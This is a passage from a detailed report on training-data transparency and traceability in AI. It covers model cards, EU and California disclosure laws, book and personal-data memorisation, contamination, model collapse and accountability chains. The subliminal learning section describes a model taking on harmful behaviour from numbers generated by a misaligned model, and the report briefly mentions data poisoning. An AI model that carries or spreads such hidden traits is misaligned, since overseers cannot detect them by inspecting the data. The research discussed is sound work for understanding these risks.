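| Data statement | Language variety and speakers | Poor results in a dialect the data lacks |
| Data statement | Annotators | Labels that reflect one group's judgement |
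| Model card | Intended and out-of-scope uses | Use on inputs the developer did not plan for |
| Model card | Results by group and condition | A good average that hides poor results for some users |
| Model card | Version and date | Test results that belong to another version |

These formats fit general-purpose models poorly. Mitchell and colleagues' two sample cards described a model that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. The developer of a smile detector can list the groups and lighting conditions that matter, but no developer can list the relevant groups and conditions for every use of a chatbot.

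The model-card proposal also let developers give only minimal information about training data when they could not give more. For example, the list of sources in Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, includes data that Google "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", which could cover almost anything the company holds.

### System cards

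OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their major models, which are longer than model cards and are meant to cover the safeguards around the model too. A system card therefore describes more of what customers use, although outsiders still can't confirm that it describes the version in service. A typical system card consists mostly of safety test results, such as how often the system helps with dangerous requests. Developers don't use the names consistently, and Google calls its release documents model cards.

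*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies tend to publish the results of capability and risk tests but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies studied adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, an overlap that can inflate scores.

### Missing and mistaken records

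Someone who builds a model from other people's datasets needs to know what their licences allow. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections. On the hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face, more than 70% of the datasets had no specified licence, and more than half of the licences that were listed were wrong. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences checked were listed under the wrong category of use, and the listed licence was often more permissive than the one the creator had chosen.

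Much of the missing information about datasets is lost when they are repackaged. One team releases a dataset, a second team combines it with hundreds of others, and the original license terms are not carried over. The Flan Collection, a popular package, contains 450 datasets. Even if each had a perfect datasheet, a developer would have to reconcile 450 documents, so Mahari and colleagues built software that combines the records into one summary.

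An audit of dataset licences cut the share listed as unspecified from 72% to 30% by checking the original papers and code pages. Much of the missing information was therefore public, but the hosting sites had not carried it over. A licence can still mislead, because the creator of a dataset may not own the text in it. The audit covered only fine-tuning data, which is easier to trace than web text for pre-training because it comes in named sets.

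Model cards are often missing too. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study in which Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face and reported that only 44.2% of models had a card. The cards varied widely in structure and content. Hugging Face hosts many hobby projects, so this figure is a poor guide to what the largest developers do.

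### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index checks whether large developers disclose 100 things, called indicators, about how they build a model, what the model does and how people use it. Twenty of the 2025 indicators concern data. For each way of acquiring data, such as licensing it or collecting it from users, one indicator requires developers to disclose the five largest sources.

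In 2025 the 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and what effects the models have. The 2025 edition, released that December, appears to be the latest.

The test became harder, so the fall does not measure only a loss of openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and made several others stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. In 2024 every company submitted a report, and companies used these reports to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including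 Anthropic and Mistral.

New entrants can't explain the whole drop, since companies scored in both years also fell:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Finding out how much of the rest is real would require scoring the 2024 documents against the 2025 indicators.

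Developers can also release a model's weights without explaining how they made it. Among developers that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

### The EU's summary of training content

Companies took part in the index voluntarily. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format:

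| Part of the template | What the developer reports | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | The developer, the model, and the types of data | Anyone checking which model the summary covers |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Datasets anyone can obtain | Researchers who want to examine them |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Licensed and other non-public data, in less detail | Rights holders |
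| 2.3 Crawled data | The programs that collected web pages, and the sites they visited | Site owners who want to block collection or make a claim |
| 2.4 User data | Data from users of the developer's services | Those users |
| 2.5–2.6 Synthetic and other data | Data that AI models generated, and anything left over | Developers whose models produced it |
| 3. Data processing | How the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content | Rights holders and regulators |

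Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for accepting broad ranges for the size of the data instead of the precise figures the group wanted. Broad ranges make the summary less useful for understanding what shaped a model, because a developer can name two sources without showing that one supplied far more text than the other.

The duty to publish the summary took effect on 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Slaughter and May's *Just in time* notes that a developer must post the summary on its own website and wherever it publicly distributes the model.

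Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and found five documents. Four were labelled as summaries and covered models from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI. The fifth was an unlabelled Microsoft file that resembled the template. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

Each document was scored on up to 242 points, some for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete and correct) and others for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it). The Swiss summary of the Apertus models did best, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's document got 33.3% and 24.5%. Microsoft responded to the template's question about training on public data with a statement that it follows the law on personal information.

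A developer that fills in the template well may score highly without revealing much. Bria AI scored 94.7% for usefulness partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail.

### What developers have published since August 2026

Five days after enforcement began, the research group behind that study reported that it had assessed 39 public summaries and that 20 were still missing, in AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models, 14 of them Google's, that appeared to need a summary but had none. The count of missing summaries is preliminary, partly because one summary can cover several related models. The lists include neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show whether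 those models have summaries.

The threat of fines probably explains much of the increase. In March, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published nothing that met the duty, though it already applied. All three have now published summaries. In early August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer that had published one, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since done so too.

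The quality is lower than in January. These are some of the lab's grades, which run from A+ to F:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Adobe Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
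| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

Small and open projects received most of the top grades. They may be more willing to disclose, but they may also have simpler data and less to fear from lawsuits.

The grades depend on judgements about what matters. The lab's researchers chose the weights and treated optional fields as compulsory. They also want the law to produce more disclosure. One person scored each of the January summaries and a second checked the scores, so the study does not measure how closely two independent graders would agree.

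The specific omissions are better evidence than the letters. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. The archive's contents differ between versions, so a site owner can't tell from the name alone whether her pages were included. No developer listed the websites its own crawlers had visited, although the template has a field for them. Some statements were vague about basic facts. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it does.

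The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Training summaries may not be its first priority. Just before enforcement began, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office would probably start with safety and security.

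### California's law and xAI's challenge

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (Civil Code section 3111) has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets before offering a generative system to Californians. The requirement covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and applies again with each substantial modification. The law exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence.

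The law lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the developer collected the data, whether it bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. The developer must also disclose any use of synthetic data. Unlike the EU template, the law does not expressly require developers to name crawlers or list websites.

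The law does not define "high-level", according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup explains that legislators used the term to replace a stricter duty to describe each dataset, because a detailed account could help competitors infer what a developer had used. The firm asks whether a bare list of sources that doesn't show who supplied which dataset would now be enough. Crowell & Moring adds that the law contains no compliance mechanism. The state could probably still sue under its general unfair competition law, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

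OpenAI's disclosure shows what a developer can offer under this standard. The company groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and says that collection began around 2018.

xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company makes three constitutional claims. It contends that the law forces it to speak, that the wording is too vague to follow, and that compulsory disclosure of trade secrets would take its property without compensation.

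On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026), he found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects less strongly than political speech. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. Even if xAI wins the appeal, it will get only temporary relief, because no court has made a final ruling on its claims.

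California argues that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where biases might come from. It also argues that the burden on xAI is light because the law requires only high-level descriptions. This defence exposes a weakness in the law, because requiring less detail makes the law easier to defend in court but the summaries less informative. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest raised the opposite worry when she asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

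### Reasons for secrecy

Competition is a good reason to keep some details private. A developer may spend heavily to find out which sources, in which proportions, produce a good model, and xAI argues that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list. This is a strong argument for withholding the exact mixture but a weak one for withholding well-known sources. A company that already names Common Crawl, for example, would reveal little by also saying which version it used.

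Fear of lawsuits is also rational, since even a developer that expects to win would rather avoid the cost of a case. Mahari and colleagues think closer copyright scrutiny has discouraged developers from acknowledging their sources, and the AI Accountability Lab found that the summaries published by August mentioned none of the data sources at issue in current AI lawsuits. But fear of lawsuits is a poor reason for the law to permit secrecy, because a writer whose work a company copied illegally needs to know the company's sources to bring a claim.

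The security argument against disclosure is that an attacker who knows which sites a developer collects from could plant harmful text there. This is a reason to delay or limit publishing a list of sites that a crawler still visits, but text planted now would not change data the developer has already collected. Documentation can also improve security. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* argues that datasheets already contain some of the facts a security review needs and that a few extra questions would supply the rest.

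Privacy matters most if someone proposes to release the data itself, which may include names, addresses and private messages. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to release it. A developer can disclose that a dataset contains personal information without exposing any of it.

### Do published documents change anyone's decisions?

Some evidence suggests that people who build models use these records. Practitioners told Mahari and colleagues that when they choose a dataset, they look at its licence, its original source, who created it and whether other developers already use it. A wrong licence listed on a hosting site can therefore lead a careful developer to use data they would otherwise have avoided.

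Public scoring also seems to influence the companies. After the first Transparency Index, some companies set up internal procedures for preparing disclosures, and Wan and colleagues report that the index influenced the EU's transparency rules. The 2025 scores suggest that this influence can fade. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. If so, pressure from buyers may increase disclosure more than a published ranking does, but a comparison of 13 companies can't establish the cause.

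There is much less evidence about whether disclosure helps the public. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California's law, argues that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. But people first have to find the documents, and the AI Accountability Lab's researchers needed a lot of manual effort to do so. OpenAI's summary was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

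Readers also need facts they can act on. A site owner who learns a crawler's name can block it. An illustrator who reads a Californian summary may learn which broad sources a developer used and when, but not whether those sources included her drawings. A housing association choosing a model for its assistant would gain little from either kind of summary, because it mainly needs to know whether the assistant's answers match its handbook. A model card with results by language would help it more, as long as the card covered its tenants' languages.

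Developers could give regulators more detail without making it public. They already meet many of their other duties under the AI Act through confidential documents, and a regulator could also check a public summary against the underlying records in confidence. That would answer much of the objection about trade secrets. But WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* reports that the Commission does not plan to audit the content itself, although it can act on complaints. A developer could therefore leave a source out of its summary, and a rights holder would have to suspect the omission before anyone looked into it.

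## What goes wrong when training data cannot be traced?

A source that a developer leaves out of its training data summary can still affect what the model produces. The model may reproduce a novel or a stranger's email address, or score well on a test because the answers were in its training data. Anyone without access to that data has to infer the cause from the outputs instead of looking for it in the data.

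### Memorised books

Training mostly teaches a model general patterns, but it can also store particular passages in the weights. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call reproducing a stored passage extraction. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists conditions that can increase memorisation, including rare text, duplicated text and larger models. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that when a sequence appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that appeared once.

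Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They calculated the probability that a model would continue a passage with exactly the book's next 50 tokens. This is the product of 50 separate probabilities, so it is normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would score only:

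0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. To check for false alarms, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. It flagged almost nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but there were striking exceptions. The table shows how much of two novels lay in passages that each of three models would reproduce at least 1% of the time. All three had trained on a collection that contained both books.

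| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of sampled passages from the whole collection, but nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. An author therefore can't tell whether a model contains her book from the developer's average memorisation rate, or even from knowing that the developer trained on the book.

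Commercial systems' safeguards against copying don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures are not a ranking. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. The systems date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

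*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper from March 2026, reported that modified commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026) objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this figure counts matches as short as five words, which can easily occur by chance. Researchers normally require about 37 words. In 24 of its 243 results, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* claimed that a model had memorised 20–51% of a book but reported no matching run longer than 20 words.

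Cooper worked on both of the other book studies and so has a stake in how people measure memorisation, but the objection is convincing. The paper never tested its method on books the models could not have seen, a test that would have shown how many matches were coincidences. Cooper accepts that its longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are real. People considering lawsuits had asked Cooper about using the paper as evidence.

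### What courts have decided about training

US copyright law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", which depends partly on whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training on books had been fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup allowed the training but not the keeping of a library of pirated books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not proved harm to their market, but he said such copying would often be illegal.

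Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither group of authors showed that a model could reproduce substantial parts of their books. The table suggests why showing this would have been difficult for Richard Kadrey, the lead claimant against Meta, who wrote *Sandman Slim*.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. The pirate libraries had catalogues that lawyers could turn into a list of books, which made it possible to work out whom to pay. No such list exists for writers whose work reached a model through an ordinary web crawl.

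On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use. It held that Ross Intelligence had infringed the copyright in headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. Ross had used material based on them to train a rival research tool. The court called it an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

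Commentators disagree about the ruling. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, presents the court's reasoning as a warning to other AI companies. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) argues that the court misapplied "merger", the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

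The ruling's reach is uncertain because Ross's tool didn't write anything. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains that the tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, and The Rio Times reports that the court distinguished it from generative AI. A decision in the combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft would be more relevant to chatbots, but those cases were still pending in November.

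European courts have focused more on what a model contains. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that song lyrics stored in a model's weights or reproduced in its answers could be infringing copies. OpenAI appealed. The same month, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the photographs. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal.

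Whether a model's weights count as a copy matters most for models that anyone can download. If such a model contains a copy of a novel, every download might distribute that copy. Cooper and colleagues note that US damages can reach $150,000 per infringed work and that courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. They also think class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because each author would need separate evidence about each book.

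### Private details

Models can memorise personal information in the same way. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of Pythia, a family of older open models. The largest model they tested reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%. The largest model reproduced 19.6% of the email addresses and about 3% of the phone numbers.

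Pythia was chosen partly because its training data are public. A researcher who gets a working phone number from a closed model can't easily tell whether the model memorised it, found it through a search tool or produced it by chance.

People also have trouble finding out whether their details are in a dataset. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. It found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed résumés. CommonPool's creators had used software to blur faces, but it missed an estimated 100 million or more.

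A model will not necessarily reproduce the personal details in its training data, and nobody outside the companies knows which commercial models used CommonPool. Even people who find their data in a dataset can have difficulty getting it removed. When someone discovered their medical records in an earlier dataset, LAION-5B, one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the dataset contained only links.

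### Illegal images

When a dataset is open, outsiders can also discover harmful material in it, as they did with LAION-5B. The dataset linked to more than five billion images, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

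LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, withdrew it at once. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version the following August, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists kept by child-protection organisations or supplied by Stanford. It considers this number an upper limit on the known material, because many of the links were probably dead. It also concluded that automatic filters alone were not reliable enough, since its own filters had missed these links.

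Cleaning LAION's dataset did not change the copies people had already downloaded. Those people can compare an old copy with the new version and delete the entries that were removed, but LAION can't make them do so. The cleaning also did not change models already trained on the dataset. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford wanted websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

Closed datasets contain such material too, but the public depends on the developer to report it. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), from the US centre that collects these reports, says 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI services in 2025 "contained no actionable information". Amazon (2026) told a Senate committee chairman in April that human reviewers had found 99.60% of the flagged items to be false alarms. The reviewers confirmed 4,376 items, and Amazon gave NCMEC any web addresses it had for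 them. Amazon says it removed every flagged item before training. A record of where each file came from would have let investigators act sooner on the real cases.

People can also plant harmful material in public data, a practice researchers call data poisoning. A developer with poor records will find that material harder to trace.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when the questions from a test are in a model's training data. The model can then memorise answers, which raises its score without making it any better at new questions. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. Its score will be:

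0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

A buyer who compared this model with an uncontaminated one that scored 65% would choose the worse of the two.

A developer can look for contamination by searching its training data for text that also appears in the test. This catches exact copies but can miss translations and paraphrases. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. The model scored about as well as GPT-4 on those tests, and the usual text searches did not detect the overlap.

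Outsiders have to look for indirect signs that a model was trained on test questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model assigns to the questions in a published test file in their original order with the probability it assigns to them in a shuffled order. A model that has never seen the file should not assign a higher probability to the original order. The comparison needs token probabilities, which many services hide, and it works poorly if the model saw the questions separately or only a few times.

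Another method is to write new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) used about 1,200 new problems written to match a popular mathematics test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of a drop. This is good evidence of overfitting in the weaker models, but it doesn't prove that they had seen the original questions. They might have trained on close imitations, or the new problems might have been slightly harder for them.

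A contamination check that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because each method detects only some kinds of contamination and companies rarely disclose overlap between their training data and test questions. Keeping test questions private, as Gray Swan does, avoids much of the problem.

### Data made by other models

More and more of the text that developers collect was itself written by AI models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each new model learns from the output of the last. The main problem is the loss of rare material. If one document in 1,000 concerns an unusual subject, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 documents contains none of them is:

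0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If a model's training sample contains no documents about a subject, the model cannot learn about it, and neither can later models trained on its output. These sampling errors build up over generations until only the most common material is left. In one experiment, Shumailov and colleagues started with a passage about medieval architecture. By the ninth generation, the model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

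This outcome depends on throwing away the human data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round, the loss was much smaller. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation either replaces the old data or adds to it. With replacement, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error after one. When the data accumulate, it never exceeds:

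1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64 times the first error

Experiments with real language and image models showed a similar contrast. Developers have little reason to delete their old data, so a complete collapse seems unlikely. But they need to know which data came from humans, and this becomes harder as unlabelled machine text spreads across the web.

Model-generated data can also carry traits that nobody can see in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number sequence and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training. In a similar experiment, a model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after training on numbers from one that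 had been taught to behave badly.

The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. This suggests that imitating the first model's output moved the second model's weights in the same direction because both had started from the same place, and that the numbers carried no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. The experiments used an artificial set-up, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. But developers commonly train models on the output of related ones, and they would need a record of which model produced the data, because checking the content would not reveal the problem.

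### What can be repaired after training

Deleting an item from a dataset protects future models but does not change the weights of existing ones. The surest repair is to retrain the model without the item, which is very expensive for a large model and possible only if the developer can find every copy. For example, long passages from a deleted novel may remain in the data because other websites quoted them.

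Unlearning is a cheaper attempt at the same result. The developer adjusts the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on certain material. It is hard to remove the material rather than just make it less likely to appear. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge targeted for removal, and 83% after the researchers compressed the weights to four-bit numbers. A host that compresses a model to save money could therefore undo the developer's unlearning without knowing it.

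An output filter blocks memorised text before it reaches the user, without changing the model's weights. It is quick to install and can cover a newly reported book or phone number the same day. But Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) showed in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that even a perfect block on exact copies lets slightly altered ones through. The filter also protects only the service that runs it. Once a developer has released the weights, other people can run the model without a filter, and the developer can't recall their copies.

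Filtering a model's outputs may satisfy an author who mainly objects to free copies of her book, but it would not satisfy a court that treated the weights themselves as an infringing copy. It would also do nothing about contaminated training data or traits the model inherited from that data. It is better to address most of these problems before training. Removing duplicates from the data reduces memorisation, and checking images against expert lists catches known illegal ones.

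### Why one output is hard to trace to its sources

If the housing association's assistant wrongly tells a tenant "seven days", someone may reasonably ask which web page taught the model that. Researchers define the influence of a training item *z* on an answer as the change in the answer's probability when the developer leaves *z* out:

influence of *z* = log *p*(answer, trained with *z*) − log *p*(answer, trained without *z*)

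Measuring each training item's influence directly would mean retraining the whole model once per item. Influence functions estimate it from the finished model by calculating how giving an item slightly more or less weight in training would have changed the model's parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence was usually spread over many training sequences.

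It is hard to assign credit or blame when many documents influence a model's answer. If 1,000 forum posts all mention seven days' notice, removing any one of them from the training data barely changes the answer, even though together they may explain the error. A writer who wants payment for her share of an answer faces the same difficulty.

*OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool for the open OLMo models, can search trillions of tokens of training data within seconds for passages that match an answer word for word. However, a match does not prove that the passage caused the answer, and the tool needs access to the full training data.

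Even when a model reproduces text verbatim, it can be unclear where the model learned it. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, and found that it had still memorised parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These passages were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other copies on the web.

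## Who controls what between the training data and the person harmed?

Even if someone found the web page from which a model learned the wrong notice period, the page's author would not be the only person to blame. The developer collected the page, the host ran the model, the housing association offered it to tenants, and a tenant acted on the answer. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty among government officials in 1980 and called it "the problem of many hands".

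### Four barriers to accountability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computing in 1996. She later helped update the argument for machine learning in a paper by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. To be accountable, in their sense, is to owe someone an explanation and possibly face a penalty. Nissenbaum identified four barriers to this:

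- **Many hands.** Several teams and companies build a system, so it is hard to find the part that failed or the person who should answer for it.
- **"Bugs".** People treat software errors as a natural hazard that is nobody's fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine, although it has no moral responsibility. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- **Ownership without liability.** Software companies claim full property rights in their products while their licences deny responsibility for the damage those products do.

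Machine learning makes the "bug" excuse more plausible, because some errors are expected. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can dismiss any single misdiagnosis as one of the expected 6%. If accuracy later falls well below 94%, they can call that a bug too, even though the cause may be negligence or distribution shift.

An expected error can still be someone's fault, because a company chose to release or use the system knowing its error rate. What counts as unavoidable also changes, and the paper points out that better debugging tools have turned some "inevitable" errors into careless ones. By the same reasoning, a wrong notice period is hard to excuse if a simple program could have copied the right one from the handbook.

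### Why companies in the chain cannot see each other

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the problem has changed since the 1990s, when software companies sold a product on a disk. An AI company now usually keeps its model on its own or rented servers. The finished service depends on several companies that each control their own part, and usually none controls the whole.

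Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but little beyond that. This is a serious problem for risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a model was made and how people will use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no company knows enough about both.

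Customers often lack the bargaining power to get this information, because a customer's whole product may depend on a developer that has thousands of customers and barely depends on any one of them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that suppliers may also keep risks confidential, may not know they have created one, or may each supply a part that becomes risky only in combination with the others. Better disclosure would help least with these combined risks, because every supplier's document could be accurate and still not mention the danger.

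Most of this is argument supported by examples. Researchers have mapped few real supply chains, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the evidence on how the companies are connected relatively underdeveloped. It is therefore unclear how often deployers know as little as Cobbe and colleagues suggest.

### Tracing the wrong notice period

When the assistant told the tenant seven days instead of 28, each party had some knowledge and some control:

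| Party | Could have known | Could have prevented | Could prove afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | That its page about seven days' notice was out of date | Little, since correcting the page would not change a trained model | What the page said, and when |
| Developer | How often the model misreports documents it is given | Some errors, through further training | Its test results and training records |
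| Host | Which version and settings it was running | Errors caused by its own changes, such as compressing the weights | The version and settings and, if it kept logs, the request and answer |
| Deployer (the association) | The right answer, and that tenants would ask | This error, by testing for it or having ordinary software supply the figure | The handbook passage, the full input and the answer, if it logged them |
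| User (the tenant) | That the handbook might say something different | The harm, by checking before she acted | What she read, if she kept a copy |

The lodger could have known, prevented and proved almost nothing.

An investigator would start with the association's logs. If the retrieval component never found the passage about lodgers, the fault lies in something the association set up. If the model received the passage and still answered "seven days", she can send the same input many times to the host and to the developer's own service. If the error appears in 12% of answers from the host and 1% from the developer, with the same model version and settings, the host's set-up is the likely cause. If both rates are 12%, the model itself is the more likely cause.

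Knowledge and control therefore come apart: the association knows the right answer, but only the developer can change the weights.

For this error, the gap matters less than it first appears. The association has the weakest excuse because it knew the correct period and could easily have prevented the mistake without changing the model. If the assistant instead reproduced a stranger's phone number from its training data, the developer would have the weaker excuse, because the association would have no reason to expect that and only the developer could have removed the number before training.

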